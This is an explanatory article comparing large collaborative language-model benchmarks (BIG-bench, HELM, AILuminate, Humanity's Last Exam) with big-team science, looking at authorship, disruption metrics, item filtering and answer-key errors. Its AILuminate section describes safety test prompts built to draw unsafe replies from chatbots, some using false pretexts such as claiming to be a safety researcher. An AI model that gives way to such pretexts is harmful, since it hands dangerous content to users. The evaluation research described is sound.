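# Large collaborative machine learning benchmarks as big-team science: BIG-bench, HELM and the MLCommons safety benchmarks

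## What the large collaborative benchmarks are

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. Since 2021, some of the best-known benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have come from unusually large groups: about 450 people for BIG-bench, 50 for Stanford University's HELM, about 100 for the safety benchmark AILuminate and nearly 1,000 for Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists and psychologists have worked in very large teams for longer and have a literature on what such teams gain and lose. It is much less settled whether benchmark builders see the same gains and losses.

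### What a benchmark item looks like

The smallest unit of a benchmark is the item, a single question or prompt. Items of one type make up a task. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, give a very simple example from a task in which the model has to work out whether a logical expression is true or false:

`(not True) or False`

"Not True" is False, and "False or False" is False, so the right answer is False. An evaluator, the person or program that judges responses, checks the model's answer against the stored one. For this item, the evaluator can be a few lines of code. The model's score on the task is the share of items it gets right. When a benchmark has many tasks, its builders usually publish some average of the task scores.

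A raw score means little without a baseline. A model that guesses at random gets half of the true-or-false items right, and Kazemi and colleagues point out that 8 of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult tasks taken from BIG-bench in 2022, have only two possible answers. Human performance is another baseline, but whether a model beats it depends on which human is the comparison. On BIG-bench's multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, according to the DeepLearning.AI news item *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, random guessing would score 25%, the average human tester scored about 61%, the best model about 76% and the best human 100%.

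People rarely care about benchmark items for their own sake. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, and care about its result on any particular mathematics test only as a sign of that ability.

### Why the tests became so broad

Older language software typically did one job, such as translation, and a test of that job was enough to judge it. Large language models learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of internet text, which includes political arguments, mathematics, history and much else. Kearns describes how researchers realised, around 2018 and 2019, that they could rephrase many jobs, such as summarising a text or judging the mood of a review, as plain-text questions, and that a larger model seemed to get better at all of them together.

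Language models can attempt almost any task that can be written down, so it is hard to decide how much a test of them should cover. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the paper that introduced HELM, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) describe how benchmarks steadily widened from single datasets such as SQuAD (reading-comprehension questions) to small bundles such as SuperGLUE and then to large collections such as BIG-bench. They also found that developers had not all adopted the same tests. They counted 405 evaluation datasets across the major papers on language models, but the original papers for Google's T5 and a model from Anthropic had none in common.

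The other pressure was that models quickly mastered benchmarks, which then had to be replaced. Models passed human performance on SuperGLUE less than 18 months after its release. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) calls this cycle "challenge-solve-and-replace" and presents BIG-bench's policy of accepting new tasks indefinitely as an attempt to escape it.

Breadth is a fairly good reason for a large team. BIG-bench and Humanity's Last Exam between them cover chess, Hindu mythology and the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew, and a group of five people is unlikely to be able to write good questions on all of these. But a team can also get breadth by collecting existing tests and running them properly, since researchers already used half of HELM's 42 test settings in mainstream evaluation.

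### Big-team science

Big-team science is research by unusually many collaborators, usually across many institutions, who pool resources for one study or product. In a well-known example from physics, the ATLAS and CMS collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, combined their measurements of the Higgs boson's mass in a 2015 paper with 5,154 authors. The same year, the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 authors, published its attempts to repeat 100 earlier psychology studies. The physicists shared machines that no single university could afford, while the psychologists mostly shared labour. An ordinary laboratory could run one replication, but the project was valuable because it had a hundred.

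BIG-bench relied on both participants' labour and companies' money. It began with the *Workshop on Enormous Language Models*, held in 2021 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The organisers asked participants to contribute tasks instead of the usual research papers, which takes labour but little money. Teams at Google and OpenAI promised to run the tasks on their own models, which had up to hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Running models that large is expensive, so this arrangement let researchers who couldn't afford to train one help test it.

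### The four projects

BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, is named after the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a test of machine intelligence. According to Synced's *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench*, the collaborators released it in June 2022 with 204 tasks; Kearns gives a later count of 450 authors. They wanted to measure what language models could do at the time and extrapolate what larger ones would do, so they ran the tasks on models whose sizes spanned six orders of magnitude. The tasks include finding the one move that wins a game of chess, guessing a film from a row of emojis and playing a part in a mock trial. Contributors could write a task as a file of questions and answers or as a Python program that queried the model and scored its output. The organisers also chose a small subset, BIG-bench Lite, for quicker runs.

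Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, on 17 November 2022. *Language Models are Changing AI*, the launch post by Bommasani, Liang and Lee, describes a year's work by a team of 50. HELM tests models on scenarios, each of which combines a task, a domain and a language, such as summarising news articles in English. For 16 core scenarios, the team measured accuracy and, where it could, six other qualities: calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Another 26 scenarios test narrower topics such as reasoning or disinformation.

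HELM's main purpose was to compare models under equal conditions. Liang and colleagues calculated that the average model had previously been evaluated on only 17.9% of the core scenarios. They raised the figure to 96.0% by running 30 models from 12 organisations themselves, with the same style of prompt for each. That took 4,939 runs, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. Several of the companies whose models they tested supplied credits or access.

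AILuminate tests safety, while the other projects mainly test ability. MLCommons launched version 1.0 in December 2024 with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that develops tools for testing AI. MLCommons is itself a nonprofit consortium, which grew out of a community for measuring the speed of machine-learning systems. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a paper with 102 authors, describes 24,000 prompts designed to draw a dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable response out of a chatbot. The prompts fall into 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to medical or legal advice without a disclaimer. Half of them form a practice set, and the other half form a confidential official set.

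AILuminate tests a system, meaning an AI model or product together with any safety filters that come with it. The test prompts have no stored right answers, and a group of language models jointly decides whether each response violates a written standard. The system then receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Ghosh and colleagues intend the results for companies that build models, companies that put them into products, and people who write standards and policy.

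The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, organised Humanity's Last Exam, which appeared in January 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best models already scored above 90% on MMLU, an older benchmark of exam-style questions, and that the organisers wanted a test hard enough to tell them apart again. Nearly 1,000 experts in 50 countries supplied questions. One asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small paired bone near a hummingbird's tail. The organisers published 2,500 questions and kept a further set private. They hoped it would be the last closed-ended academic exam of its breadth that models would need, though they expected other kinds of benchmark to follow.

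| Project | First release | Organisers | People | Institutions | Size | Purpose | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench | June 2022 | Open collaboration, with teams at Google and OpenAI | 444 authors at release, later 450 | 132 | 204 tasks | Measure and extrapolate abilities | Synced; Kearns |
| HELM | November 2022 | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | 50 authors | One research centre | 42 scenarios, 30 models | Compare models under equal conditions | Liang and colleagues |
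| AILuminate 1.0 | December 2024 | MLCommons, AI Verify Foundation | 102 authors | 79 listed affiliations | 24,000 prompts | Grade the safety of chatbots | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | Nearly 1,000 question contributors | Over 500 | 2,500 public questions | Test expert academic knowledge | Phan and colleagues |

The differences in size are hard to compare. A BIG-bench task is a group of items, whereas each question in Humanity's Last Exam is a single item. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions to the exam, and its author list also includes organisers and auditors. AILuminate's 79 affiliations include two entries for Meta and one for "Independent".

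### Three ways of organising the work

BIG-bench and Humanity's Last Exam both relied on an open call, in which the organisers announced what they wanted, anyone could submit, and reviewers decided what to keep. Coverage therefore depends heavily on who contributes. This can be an advantage, and *Multimodal Deep Learning* credits BIG-bench's open submission rule with bringing in languages other than English. BIG-bench contributors designed whole tasks, while contributors to the exam could submit a single question. The exam's organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

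Fifty people at a single centre built HELM. Liang and colleagues first mapped the scenarios and metrics that one might want, then chose a feasible subset. The map let them name what they had left out, such as languages other than English. An open call has no such map unless the organisers make one. HELM is the weakest example of big-team science among the four, since its team was large but hardly dispersed. This makes it useful for comparison, because if HELM shares a fault with BIG-bench, the spread of BIG-bench's contributors over 132 institutions probably did not cause it.

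AILuminate came from MLCommons, an industry consortium. A working group open to anyone made the design decisions by consensus, and MLCommons bought the prompts from three outside suppliers, so the paper's author list does not identify who wrote them. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this arrangement provides more resources and longer upkeep than universities could manage alone.

Some people worked on more than one of these projects. Percy Liang, the HELM paper's first author, is one of AILuminate's three chairs, and Yifan Mai is on both author lists. The four projects are therefore not independent trials of how to organise a benchmark, and people may well have carried lessons from one to the next.

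### What the evidence has to answer

Counting authors does not settle whether a benchmark shows the strengths or the weaknesses of big-team science. Research on large teams elsewhere suggests risks as well as benefits, and for benchmarks they come down to five questions:

- Are the tasks good? More contributors bring more expertise, but also more items that somebody has to check.
- How was the effort distributed? A list of 450 names is compatible with even sharing and with a dozen people doing nearly everything.
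- What did it take to become an author? The authorship threshold is the least contribution that earns a place on the list. If it is very low, the result may be authorship inflation, the growth of author lists beyond what the listed people's contributions justify.
- Who had control? The people who supply the questions need not be the people who choose among them, pay for the work or publish the results.
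- How long did the benchmark stay useful?

A benchmark can lose its value in several ways. It is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Kazemi and colleagues report that this happened to BBH, with the best models scoring above 90%. A benchmark is superseded when another replaces it in common use. Kazemi and colleagues built BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) as a successor to the saturated BBH, with a harder counterpart for each of its 23 tasks. But researchers might also abandon a benchmark that still separates models, simply because a rival is cheaper to run.

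Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. A model that has seen the items can answer from memory, and its score then overstates its ability. Liang and colleagues conceded that they had a limited understanding of how far contamination affected the models they tested. Contamination also makes it harder to judge whether a benchmark is saturated, because models can appear to have solved it when they have only memorised part of it.

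## What research on large teams in other sciences predicts

Psychologists turned to very large teams after many of their published findings failed to hold up when other laboratories repeated the studies. In *The Benefits, Barriers, and Risks of Big-Team Science*, Forscher, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2022) name five problems they hope such teams can ease. Repeated studies often give different results (replicability), and results from one group of people may not hold for another (generalisability). Researchers struggle to choose a good research strategy. Different analysts can draw different conclusions from the same data (inferential reproducibility), and rerunning an analysis does not always return the original numbers (computational reproducibility). Forscher and colleagues suspect that all five problems arise because the typical study gets too few resources, including too little thought.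 If so, pooling money, labour and ideas should help with all of them.

The argument applies fairly well to benchmarks, since a broad test needs experts to write the questions, people to check the answers and money to run the models.

Universities, however, developed around a lead researcher with dependent trainees, and Forscher and colleagues argue that their incentives and infrastructure hinder lasting large collaborations. For example, Jay Van Bavel, a psychologist who led a study with 255 authors and data from 67 countries, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Four Insights to Guide Big-Team Science Projects* that universities tell some tenure-track researchers to avoid working with their mentors or senior colleagues, so that their independence is visible. Funding is another obstacle. The Psychological Science Accelerator, a worldwide network of laboratories that run studies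 together, relied mostly on volunteers until 2021, according to the Einstein Foundation (2022). It then received a grant of nearly $1 million, which paid for further projects and three new posts.

Forscher and colleagues also anticipate several risks, though they do not measure them. Unaccountable leaders might take over a large organisation, or it might become too conservative or make large-scale mistakes. Without properly paid staff in clear roles, it may also be mismanaged and run out of money.

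### Team size and disruptive work

Of these risks, conservatism has the most data behind it, although the data are hard to interpret. The best-known evidence comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, the preprint of an article that appeared in *Nature* in 2019. They analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects to see whether small teams more often send a field in a new direction. Their measure, the disruption index, relies on citations:

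`D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)`

F is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. If later researchers cite only the paper, D is 1, and the paper has displaced its predecessors. If they always cite it together with its predecessors, D is −1, and the paper has developed existing work. With F = 6, B = 2 and R = 2, D is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2 + 2), or 0.4.

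Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell with each additional team member, dropping by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software as teams grew from one person to fifty. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but their papers were 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive 5%. Some of this is because different people do different kinds of research, but nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author and controlled for topic.

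Critics have mostly attacked the index. Suppose the paper in the example had a longer reference list, so that R was 32 instead of 2. D would drop from 0.4 to 0.1, although later papers cited it exactly as before. Reference lists have grown over time. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) reports that the average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Teams grew over the same period, so team size and low disruption would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Petersen and colleagues also object to the use of percentile ranks, because most papers have a D so close to zero that a tiny difference can move a paper far up or down the ranking. In their analysis of 7.8 million articles, the effect of team size was no larger than noise, and its direction reversed for teams of eight or more.

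Statisticians can also try every defensible combination of data and method to see whether a result depends on a particular one. Leibel and Bornmann (2025) did this for team size in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*. They found that larger teams scored lower on disruption across reasonable choices, but doubt that such a small difference matters in practice.

The dispute resumed in October 2026 with the paper *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. Using 47 million papers, Huang and Xie (2026) randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a new index, which compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. The mean score on this index rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

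Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defended the disputed study, of which Wu is the first author, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They argue that the new index makes almost everything look disruptive, because most papers cite many obscure works that later researchers would have ignored anyway. Their example is a Nobel-winning paper that reported creating an exotic state of matter in sodium after another group had created it in rubidium. Its score is −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the old index, and 106 of these had positive scores on the new one. They also compared papers with equally long reference lists and still found that larger teams more often produced strongly developmental work.

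The reply identifies serious problems with the new index, but it does not show that the effect is large. The dispute has limited bearing on benchmarks. Wu and colleagues found exceptions in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, so the journal database they used is a poor guide. Huang and Xie put all teams of ten or more into one group, so their results are little evidence about a team of 450. Developing existing ideas is also hardly a fault in a measuring instrument. Conservatism in a benchmark would be closer to a preference for familiar tests. HELM drew heavily on such tests, but they suit its purpose of comparing models under equal conditions.

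### Careers and coordination

Large teams may also be bad for their junior members. In 2024, Donna Ginther, an economist at the University of Kansas, and her co-authors linked the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, which records the careers of people with PhDs, to publication data on team size. Research Professional News reports that as average team size grew, junior researchers were less likely to win promotion, funding or tenure, and more likely to leave academia. Ginther and her co-authors think this is because employers can learn little from a long author list about who had the important ideas.

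The news report gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to judge how much they matter. They also concern people whose careers depend on team papers, so they probably apply better to the team of 50 that worked on HELM for a year than to a professor who sent a single question to Humanity's Last Exam.

For the daily running of large projects, the best evidence is a survey of the people who manage them. Vaidis, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Big Team Science*, a paper in the journal *Collabra: Psychology*, started from a session in which 39 project leaders listed about 100 problems they had met or feared. A smaller group condensed the list to 75, and 32 experienced managers rated each problem from 1 to 4 for frequency and for severity. These are some of the problems that the paper singles out:

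| Problem | Most common rating for frequency | Most common rating for severity |
|---|---|---|
| Securing funding | 4 | 4 |
| Missed deadlines | 4 | 4 |
| Keeping track of changes | 4 | 4 |
| Diffusion of responsibility | 3–4 | 4 |
| Lead team abandons the project | 2 | 4 |

Vaidis and colleagues warn that data quality can suffer when so many people share a job that nobody feels responsible for it. They add that a larger team does not necessarily mean less work for each member, because coordination takes time. Van Bavel describes similar problems for the Association for Psychological Science. He tried to keep people involved by giving co-authors early access to the data for their own papers, which led to more than 50 further publications.

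The ratings are opinions rather than counts of problems, and they come from a small group of people, most of whom co-wrote the paper. The low frequency rating for abandonment is particularly doubtful because, as Vaidis and colleagues point out, the respondents had completed their projects, so the survey largely missed people whose projects collapsed.

### What a large team makes possible

Despite these costs, large teams have produced studies that no ordinary laboratory could have run. *How to build up big team science* (Baumgartner, Alessandroni and colleagues, 2023) describes several. ManyPrimates tested short-term memory in 421 animals from 41 species. ManyBabies used three procedures to test whether infants around the world prefer the way adults speak to babies, so that its members could see whether the result depended on the language or the method. More people can also improve a study's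 design before anyone collects data. After a small group of experts had spent nearly a year planning the Many Smiles Collaboration, a wider group of collaborators still found a lot to improve.

Variety can matter more than size alone. *Finding the right power balance* cites a simulation in which the true effect varied by place and time. One large study was more likely than several small ones to report an effect that did not exist. A benchmark with many kinds of task has a similar advantage, because its users are less likely to overrate a model that happens to be good at one kind of puzzle.

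An open invitation does not guarantee variety, though. *The Rise, Impact, and Imbalances of Big Team Psychology*, an analysis of about three million articles, found that five countries accounted for over half of author positions. In one of Van Bavel's projects, only collaborators from rich countries could afford representative samples.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of this evidence comes from psychology, where a collaboration usually runs one protocol at many sites. If 50 laboratories measure the same effect, and each is typically off by 10 points in a random direction, their average is typically off by about 1.4 points. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, so the error shrinks with the square root of the number of laboratories.

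Benchmark errors do not necessarily shrink as a benchmark grows. If 5% of a benchmark's stored answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 95%, whether there are 100 items or 100,000. Adding items reduces the random variation in a score but does not correct the wrong answers. *Is Open Science Neoliberal?* cites high-energy physics as a field in which the division of labour allows several cross-checks for error. But contributors to an open call mostly write different tasks, so they do not check one another's work simply by taking part, and the organisers have to arrange the checking separately.

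The difference also can limit the damage from a single mistake. A misleading questionnaire spoils the results at every site that uses it, whereas a mistake by one BIG-bench contributor may affect only one of 204 tasks, or about 0.5% of an average that weights every task equally. To affect many tasks, a mistake would have to be in something they share, such as the scoring code or the rules for accepting submissions. In AILuminate, an obvious place for such a mistake is the group of language models that judges every response.

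The Strengthening Democracy Challenge, which Baumgartner and colleagues also describe, is a closer match for the open calls. Its organisers invited ideas for increasing Americans' commitment to democratic principles, received 252 and chose 25 with the help of an advisory board. They then tested all 25 in one survey experiment with about 32,000 participants. BIG-bench and Humanity's Last Exam also solicited many ideas and selected among them, but they use the selected tasks to test models, whereas the challenge tested the ideas themselves.

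A benchmark is also an instrument that other people keep using, so an error in it affects the score of each new model tested on it, whereas an error in a published study may mislead its readers. Users who return to the same items have many chances to notice errors, but someone has to correct them, possibly years after the original paper has earned its authors all the credit it will. Unstable funding and the loss of the lead team should therefore hurt a benchmark more than a single study.

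The problems psychologists had with volunteers apply more to BIG-bench than to Humanity's Last Exam or AILuminate, whose organisers paid for some or all of their questions.

### Five predictions

This research is too imprecise to give exact thresholds, so the numbers below are judgement calls. With specific numbers, later evidence can prove the predictions wrong.

- Are the tasks good? Open calls will produce broad coverage but uneven quality. Auditors should find at least twice the error rate in the worst subjects or task types as in the best. Roughly equal rates would refute this, and if tests by small teams are just as uneven, team size is probably not the cause.
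- How was the effort distributed? The most active tenth of contributors will have done more than half of the recorded work. A share below a quarter would refute the prediction.
- What did it take to become an author? One small accepted contribution will be enough, and readers will be unable to tell what most of the listed people did. Humanity's Last Exam already meets the first half of this prediction. A published statement that ties each name to a substantial piece of work would refute it for the project concerned.
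- Who had control? A small group of organisers, or the organisations that pay, will make the main decisions, and contributors will have no formal way to overrule them. Votes or appeals that changed an important decision would count against this. AILuminate, with its open working group, is the likeliest exception.
- How long did the benchmark stay useful? Upkeep will follow money. Projects that depend on volunteers should stop correcting and extending their benchmarks within about two years of publication, while those with paid staff carry on. The prediction fails if volunteers keep a benchmark going for longer, or if funded projects stop just as early. If models saturate even a well-maintained benchmark, progress in AI explains its decline better than the size of the team does.

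## Project documents: how tasks were chosen and checked

Whether an open call produces uneven tests depends largely on how each item is handled between proposal and release. Somebody has to decide what to test, write the item, supply the right answer or a rule for judging responses, check the item and try to keep it out of models' training data. The four projects did these jobs in very different ways. Their own papers are good evidence of the rules they set, but weaker evidence of how carefully people followed them.

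### Where the items came from

Contributors proposed BIG-bench tasks as additions to the project's public files on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and comment on one another's changes. The people who proposed a task also wrote its questions and supplied its answers, and other contributors reviewed it. Synced reports that tasks submitted after the release would also go through peer review.

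According to Phan and colleagues, contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to submit each question with a short answer, a detailed solution, the subject, and their own name and institution. The organisers refused open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction. Prizes for the best questions totalled $500,000.

Liang and colleagues chose HELM's scenarios themselves, without a call for submissions. They drew up a taxonomy of possible scenarios and metrics, then picked scenarios that gave the broadest coverage, resembled real uses and that a small team could run. The 21 scenarios that were new to mainstream evaluation include WikiFact, which the team built to test factual knowledge, and ICE, an existing collection of English from different countries.

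Ghosh and colleagues describe how MLCommons chose the suppliers from which it bought the prompts for AILuminate. It considered more than 25 candidates, some it already knew and some that had answered a public call, and invited six to write full proposals and attend an interview. Six MLCommons members scored the proposals on the strength of the organisation, the proposal itself, previous work, method and cost, while a seventh managed the process without scoring. After a second interview, MLCommons chose three suppliers, which provided roughly equal numbers of prompts. This is a sensible way to weed out weak suppliers, but the scores are a poor guide to the quality of any particular prompt.

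MLCommons also set quotas of 1,000 prompts for each of the 12 hazard categories in each half of the 24,000 English prompts. Suppliers had to divide their prompts evenly between two kinds of imaginary user: naive users, who ask directly for something dangerous, and knowledgeable users, who add a misleading context, such as a claim to be an AI safety researcher. Neither is an expert attacker who adapts to the system's replies. The quotas ensure that every category has prompts, which an open call can't guarantee, but there may be fewer than 24,000 separate ideas because suppliers could write some prompts as variants of an original one.

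### Coverage and inherited errors in HELM

HELM raised the average model's coverage of the 16 core scenarios from 17.9% to 96.0%, or from just under three scenarios to more than 15. The earlier figure is generous, since Liang and colleagues counted any published result, however the test was run. Technical problems with particular models account for the missing 4%.

HELM's uniform procedure probably matters as much as its coverage. It used a simple standard prompt, with five worked examples before the new question. Liang and colleagues found that changing the prompt could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. If one company tunes its prompts carefully and another uses plain ones, the prompts may account for the entire difference in their published scores. A common prompt removes that problem, although the team acknowledges that it may suit some models better than others.

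The team measured 98 of the 112 possible pairings of its seven metrics with the core scenarios. Some of these measurements reveal weaknesses that an accuracy score doesn't show. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the score of a model from Microsoft and Nvidia dropped from 72.6% to 38.9% when the team altered the text, for example by adding typos.

None of this checks the stored answers. When HELM uses an existing dataset, it keeps the answers that came with it, including any wrong ones. These errors can put models in the wrong order even though every model gets the same items. If 4 of 100 stored answers are wrong, a model that gives all 100 true answers scores 96. Another model that gets 94 of the other 96 items right and repeats the four wrong answers, perhaps because it saw the dataset in training, scores 98 and ranks higher.

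*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) cites an audit of ten test sets which showed that wrong labels in real datasets can change the ranking of models. Such errors can remain even after years of heavy use. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers have tested image-recognition systems for well over a decade. When people relabelled the 50,000 images in its validation set, the part used for testing, their labels implied that 11.1% of the originals were wrong. A separate relabelling put the figure at 15.7%. HELM does not use ImageNet, so these figures don't measure HELM's own error rate.

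The HELM team published every prompt and response, so outsiders can look for bad items. If none of 30 models gives the stored answer to a question, someone should probably check that answer.

### Filtering by model failure

Humanity's Last Exam automatically tested each question on several leading models before any reviewer saw it. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared their answers with the contributor's. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could qualify if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 went on to human review. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to adjust the question, for example by adding more answer choices.

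The filter removes easy questions very efficiently. But it only checks whether the models disagree with the contributor, so it can't distinguish a hard question from one with a wrong answer. A wrong answer actually helps a question to qualify, because a model that solves the problem correctly will count as having failed. Guo gives a formula for the result:

`θ = π × c / f`

Here π is the share of items with wrong answers before the filter, and θ is their share afterwards. The share of all items that survive is f, and the share of items with wrong answers that survive is c. If 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong answers, and the models fail on all 50 and on 100 of the other 950, then 150 questions survive and a third of them have wrong answers (0.05 × 1 / 0.15 ≈ 0.33). The share rises because the filter removes 850 questions with correct answers and none with wrong answers.

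For Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts reached reviewers, so f was about 0.19. If 3% of the attempts had wrong answers and the models failed on all of those, 2,100 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or about 16%, would have had wrong answers. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because nobody knows the true share of attempts with wrong answers, and some attempts may have been new versions of the same question.

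Guo tested the effect on ImageNet, where the two relabellings make it possible to count the errors. Keeping only the images that one standard classifier got wrong raised the share of wrong labels from 11.1% to 28%. When Guo kept only the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 1,892 remained, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard example a benchmark builder wants.

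These figures imply that about a fifth of the mislabelled images survived the strictest filter, compared with under 2% of the correctly labelled ones. So c can be well below 1, since models sometimes make the same mistake as the person who wrote the label. Such shared mistakes should be rarer when the answer is an exact number than when it is a choice among image categories, but a contributor and a model can still share a popular misconception.

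Choosing items that a model gets wrong doesn't always raise the share of wrong labels. The builders of ImageNet-A chose photographs that a classifier got wrong, and human annotators then selected clear images of single objects. Guo estimated that 10% of its labels were wrong, which is no worse than ImageNet itself. The annotators may have removed many of the errors, but using only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories also weakens the effect. The builders of a similar set, ImageNet-Hard, removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, yet 32% of the images it took from ImageNet still had no correct label. Guo's paper is a single-author preprint about photographs, and its percentages should not be applied to exam questions. The same mechanism can affect exams, however, and the damage depends on how well people check the questions that remain after filtering.

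Keeping only the questions that models fail causes another problem, even when every reference answer is correct. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues that this filtering can remove from the test skills that the task requires but the filtering model already has. The resulting test is less varied, and a low score on it is hard to interpret. Phan and colleagues accept part of this point. They write that the low scores on their exam are partly by design and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

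BIG-bench's organisers also wanted tasks that current models had not solved, but people took the tests as well. BBH is a later subset of difficult tasks. Inspect Evals' *BBH*, the documentation for a ready-to-run version of the test, describes them as tasks on which earlier models had not outperformed the average human rater. If a fifth of a task's stored answers are wrong, a knowledgeable person and a capable model both lose about a fifth of their marks, so comparing models with people gives some protection against selecting a task merely because of wrong answers.

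### What reviewers could check

*Toward Next-Gen Language Models* mentions ten criteria that reviewers used to judge BIG-bench tasks, including that a task should make sense to humans, be unsolved by current models, and not be "solvable by memorizing the internet". Synced adds that tasks had to be new and that the collection was supposed to span many topics and languages.

A careful reviewer can tell whether a task makes sense, but will find it much harder to tell whether a model could have memorised the answers, because companies often don't disclose their training data. Failing to find a question on the web is only weak evidence that it wasn't in that data. A reviewer who doesn't know Hindu mythology also can't verify a long list of answers about it. Automatic checks can catch badly formatted files and programs that crash, but they don't detect wrong answers that are correctly formatted.

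Reviewers also had to accept a particular way of posing and scoring each task. According to Synced, the collaborators found that apparent breakthroughs in larger models depended on exactly how a task was specified, and that even measurements made by a program could be highly subjective. Two versions of a task might both look reasonable to a reviewer but lead to different conclusions about the same model.

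The human raters provided a partial check on BIG-bench's stored answers. The best rater scored 100% on the Hindu mythology questions, so at least one person agreed with every stored answer that they saw. Low human scores are harder to interpret, because difficult questions, wrong stored answers and careless raters can all cause them.

Humanity's Last Exam had a more formal review process. Reviewers had graduate degrees and chose which questions to review from their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, and contributors could improve it in response. In the second, organisers and a group of particularly thorough reviewers picked the best questions. The organisers knew that stumping a model was not enough, and they instructed reviewers to look for questions with a single, objectively correct answer.

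The instructions didn't require reviewers to verify that the contributor's answer was correct. Reviewers were supposed to check that it made sense as a possible response, but they could accept it if they lacked the knowledge to do so or if solving the question would take more than five minutes. The organisers expected a typical review to take three to five minutes. In the first-round scoring guide, the marks from 0 to 5 mostly concern difficulty, level and the need for revision. Doubts about the answer appear only under a separate option, "Unsure".

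With a time limit of three to five minutes per review, reviewing 13,000 questions one to three times takes between 650 and 3,250 hours. If solving a question properly takes an hour, which seems a modest estimate for research-level problems, solving all of them once would take 13,000 hours. The organisers chose to read every question quickly and then examine samples closely.

Phan and colleagues describe two such examinations before release, each of 200 questions. Experts tried to verify the answers, and the question writers could reply to objections. The first sample revealed common types of faulty question, such as those that relied on rounded numbers and those from contributors with low acceptance rates. The organisers then removed or revised similar questions outside the sample. In the second sample, experts still disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the answers.

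After publication, the organisers invited the public to report errors and recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full. They also looked for questions that models could answer only with a web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. This keeps the exam difficult, but it may also have removed questions whose stored answers were unusually trustworthy because they matched another source. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that an outside company, FutureHouse, also checked the exam and disputed over a quarter of its chemistry and biology answers.

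### AILuminate's spot checks and raters

When the suppliers delivered their prompts, MLCommons used software to analyse their length and variety. Fifteen volunteers then read samples to judge whether the prompts were realistic. Each volunteer read 30 to 50, so the total number of readings was between:

`15 × 30 = 450` and `15 × 50 = 750`

Even 750 readings would cover only about 3% of the 24,000 English prompts. The true share is lower because the checks also covered prompts the suppliers wrote in French, Hindi and Simplified Chinese. If the readings were split evenly among the four languages, about 110 to 190 were of English prompts, which is less than 1% of the 24,000. Some volunteers may also have read the same prompts, which would lower the share further.

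If a fifth of all the English prompts were unrealistic, even 110 random readings would almost certainly reveal it, but faults confined to one category are much easier to miss. If the English readings were spread evenly over the 12 hazard categories, there would be between 9 and 16 in each. If 5% of the prompts in a category had some fault, a random sample of 16 would contain none of them 44% of the time, and a sample of 9 would contain none 63% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues report that all the suppliers generally passed, which is decent evidence against widespread problems but not against problems confined to one category.

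AILuminate's prompts have no stored answers, so the equivalent of a wrong answer in an exam's answer key is a wrong verdict on a chatbot's response. Language models give these verdicts, and MLCommons trained some of them using human judgements. It hired two companies to label a sample of responses from several AI systems. Three raters judged whether each response violated the written standard, and the majority decided.

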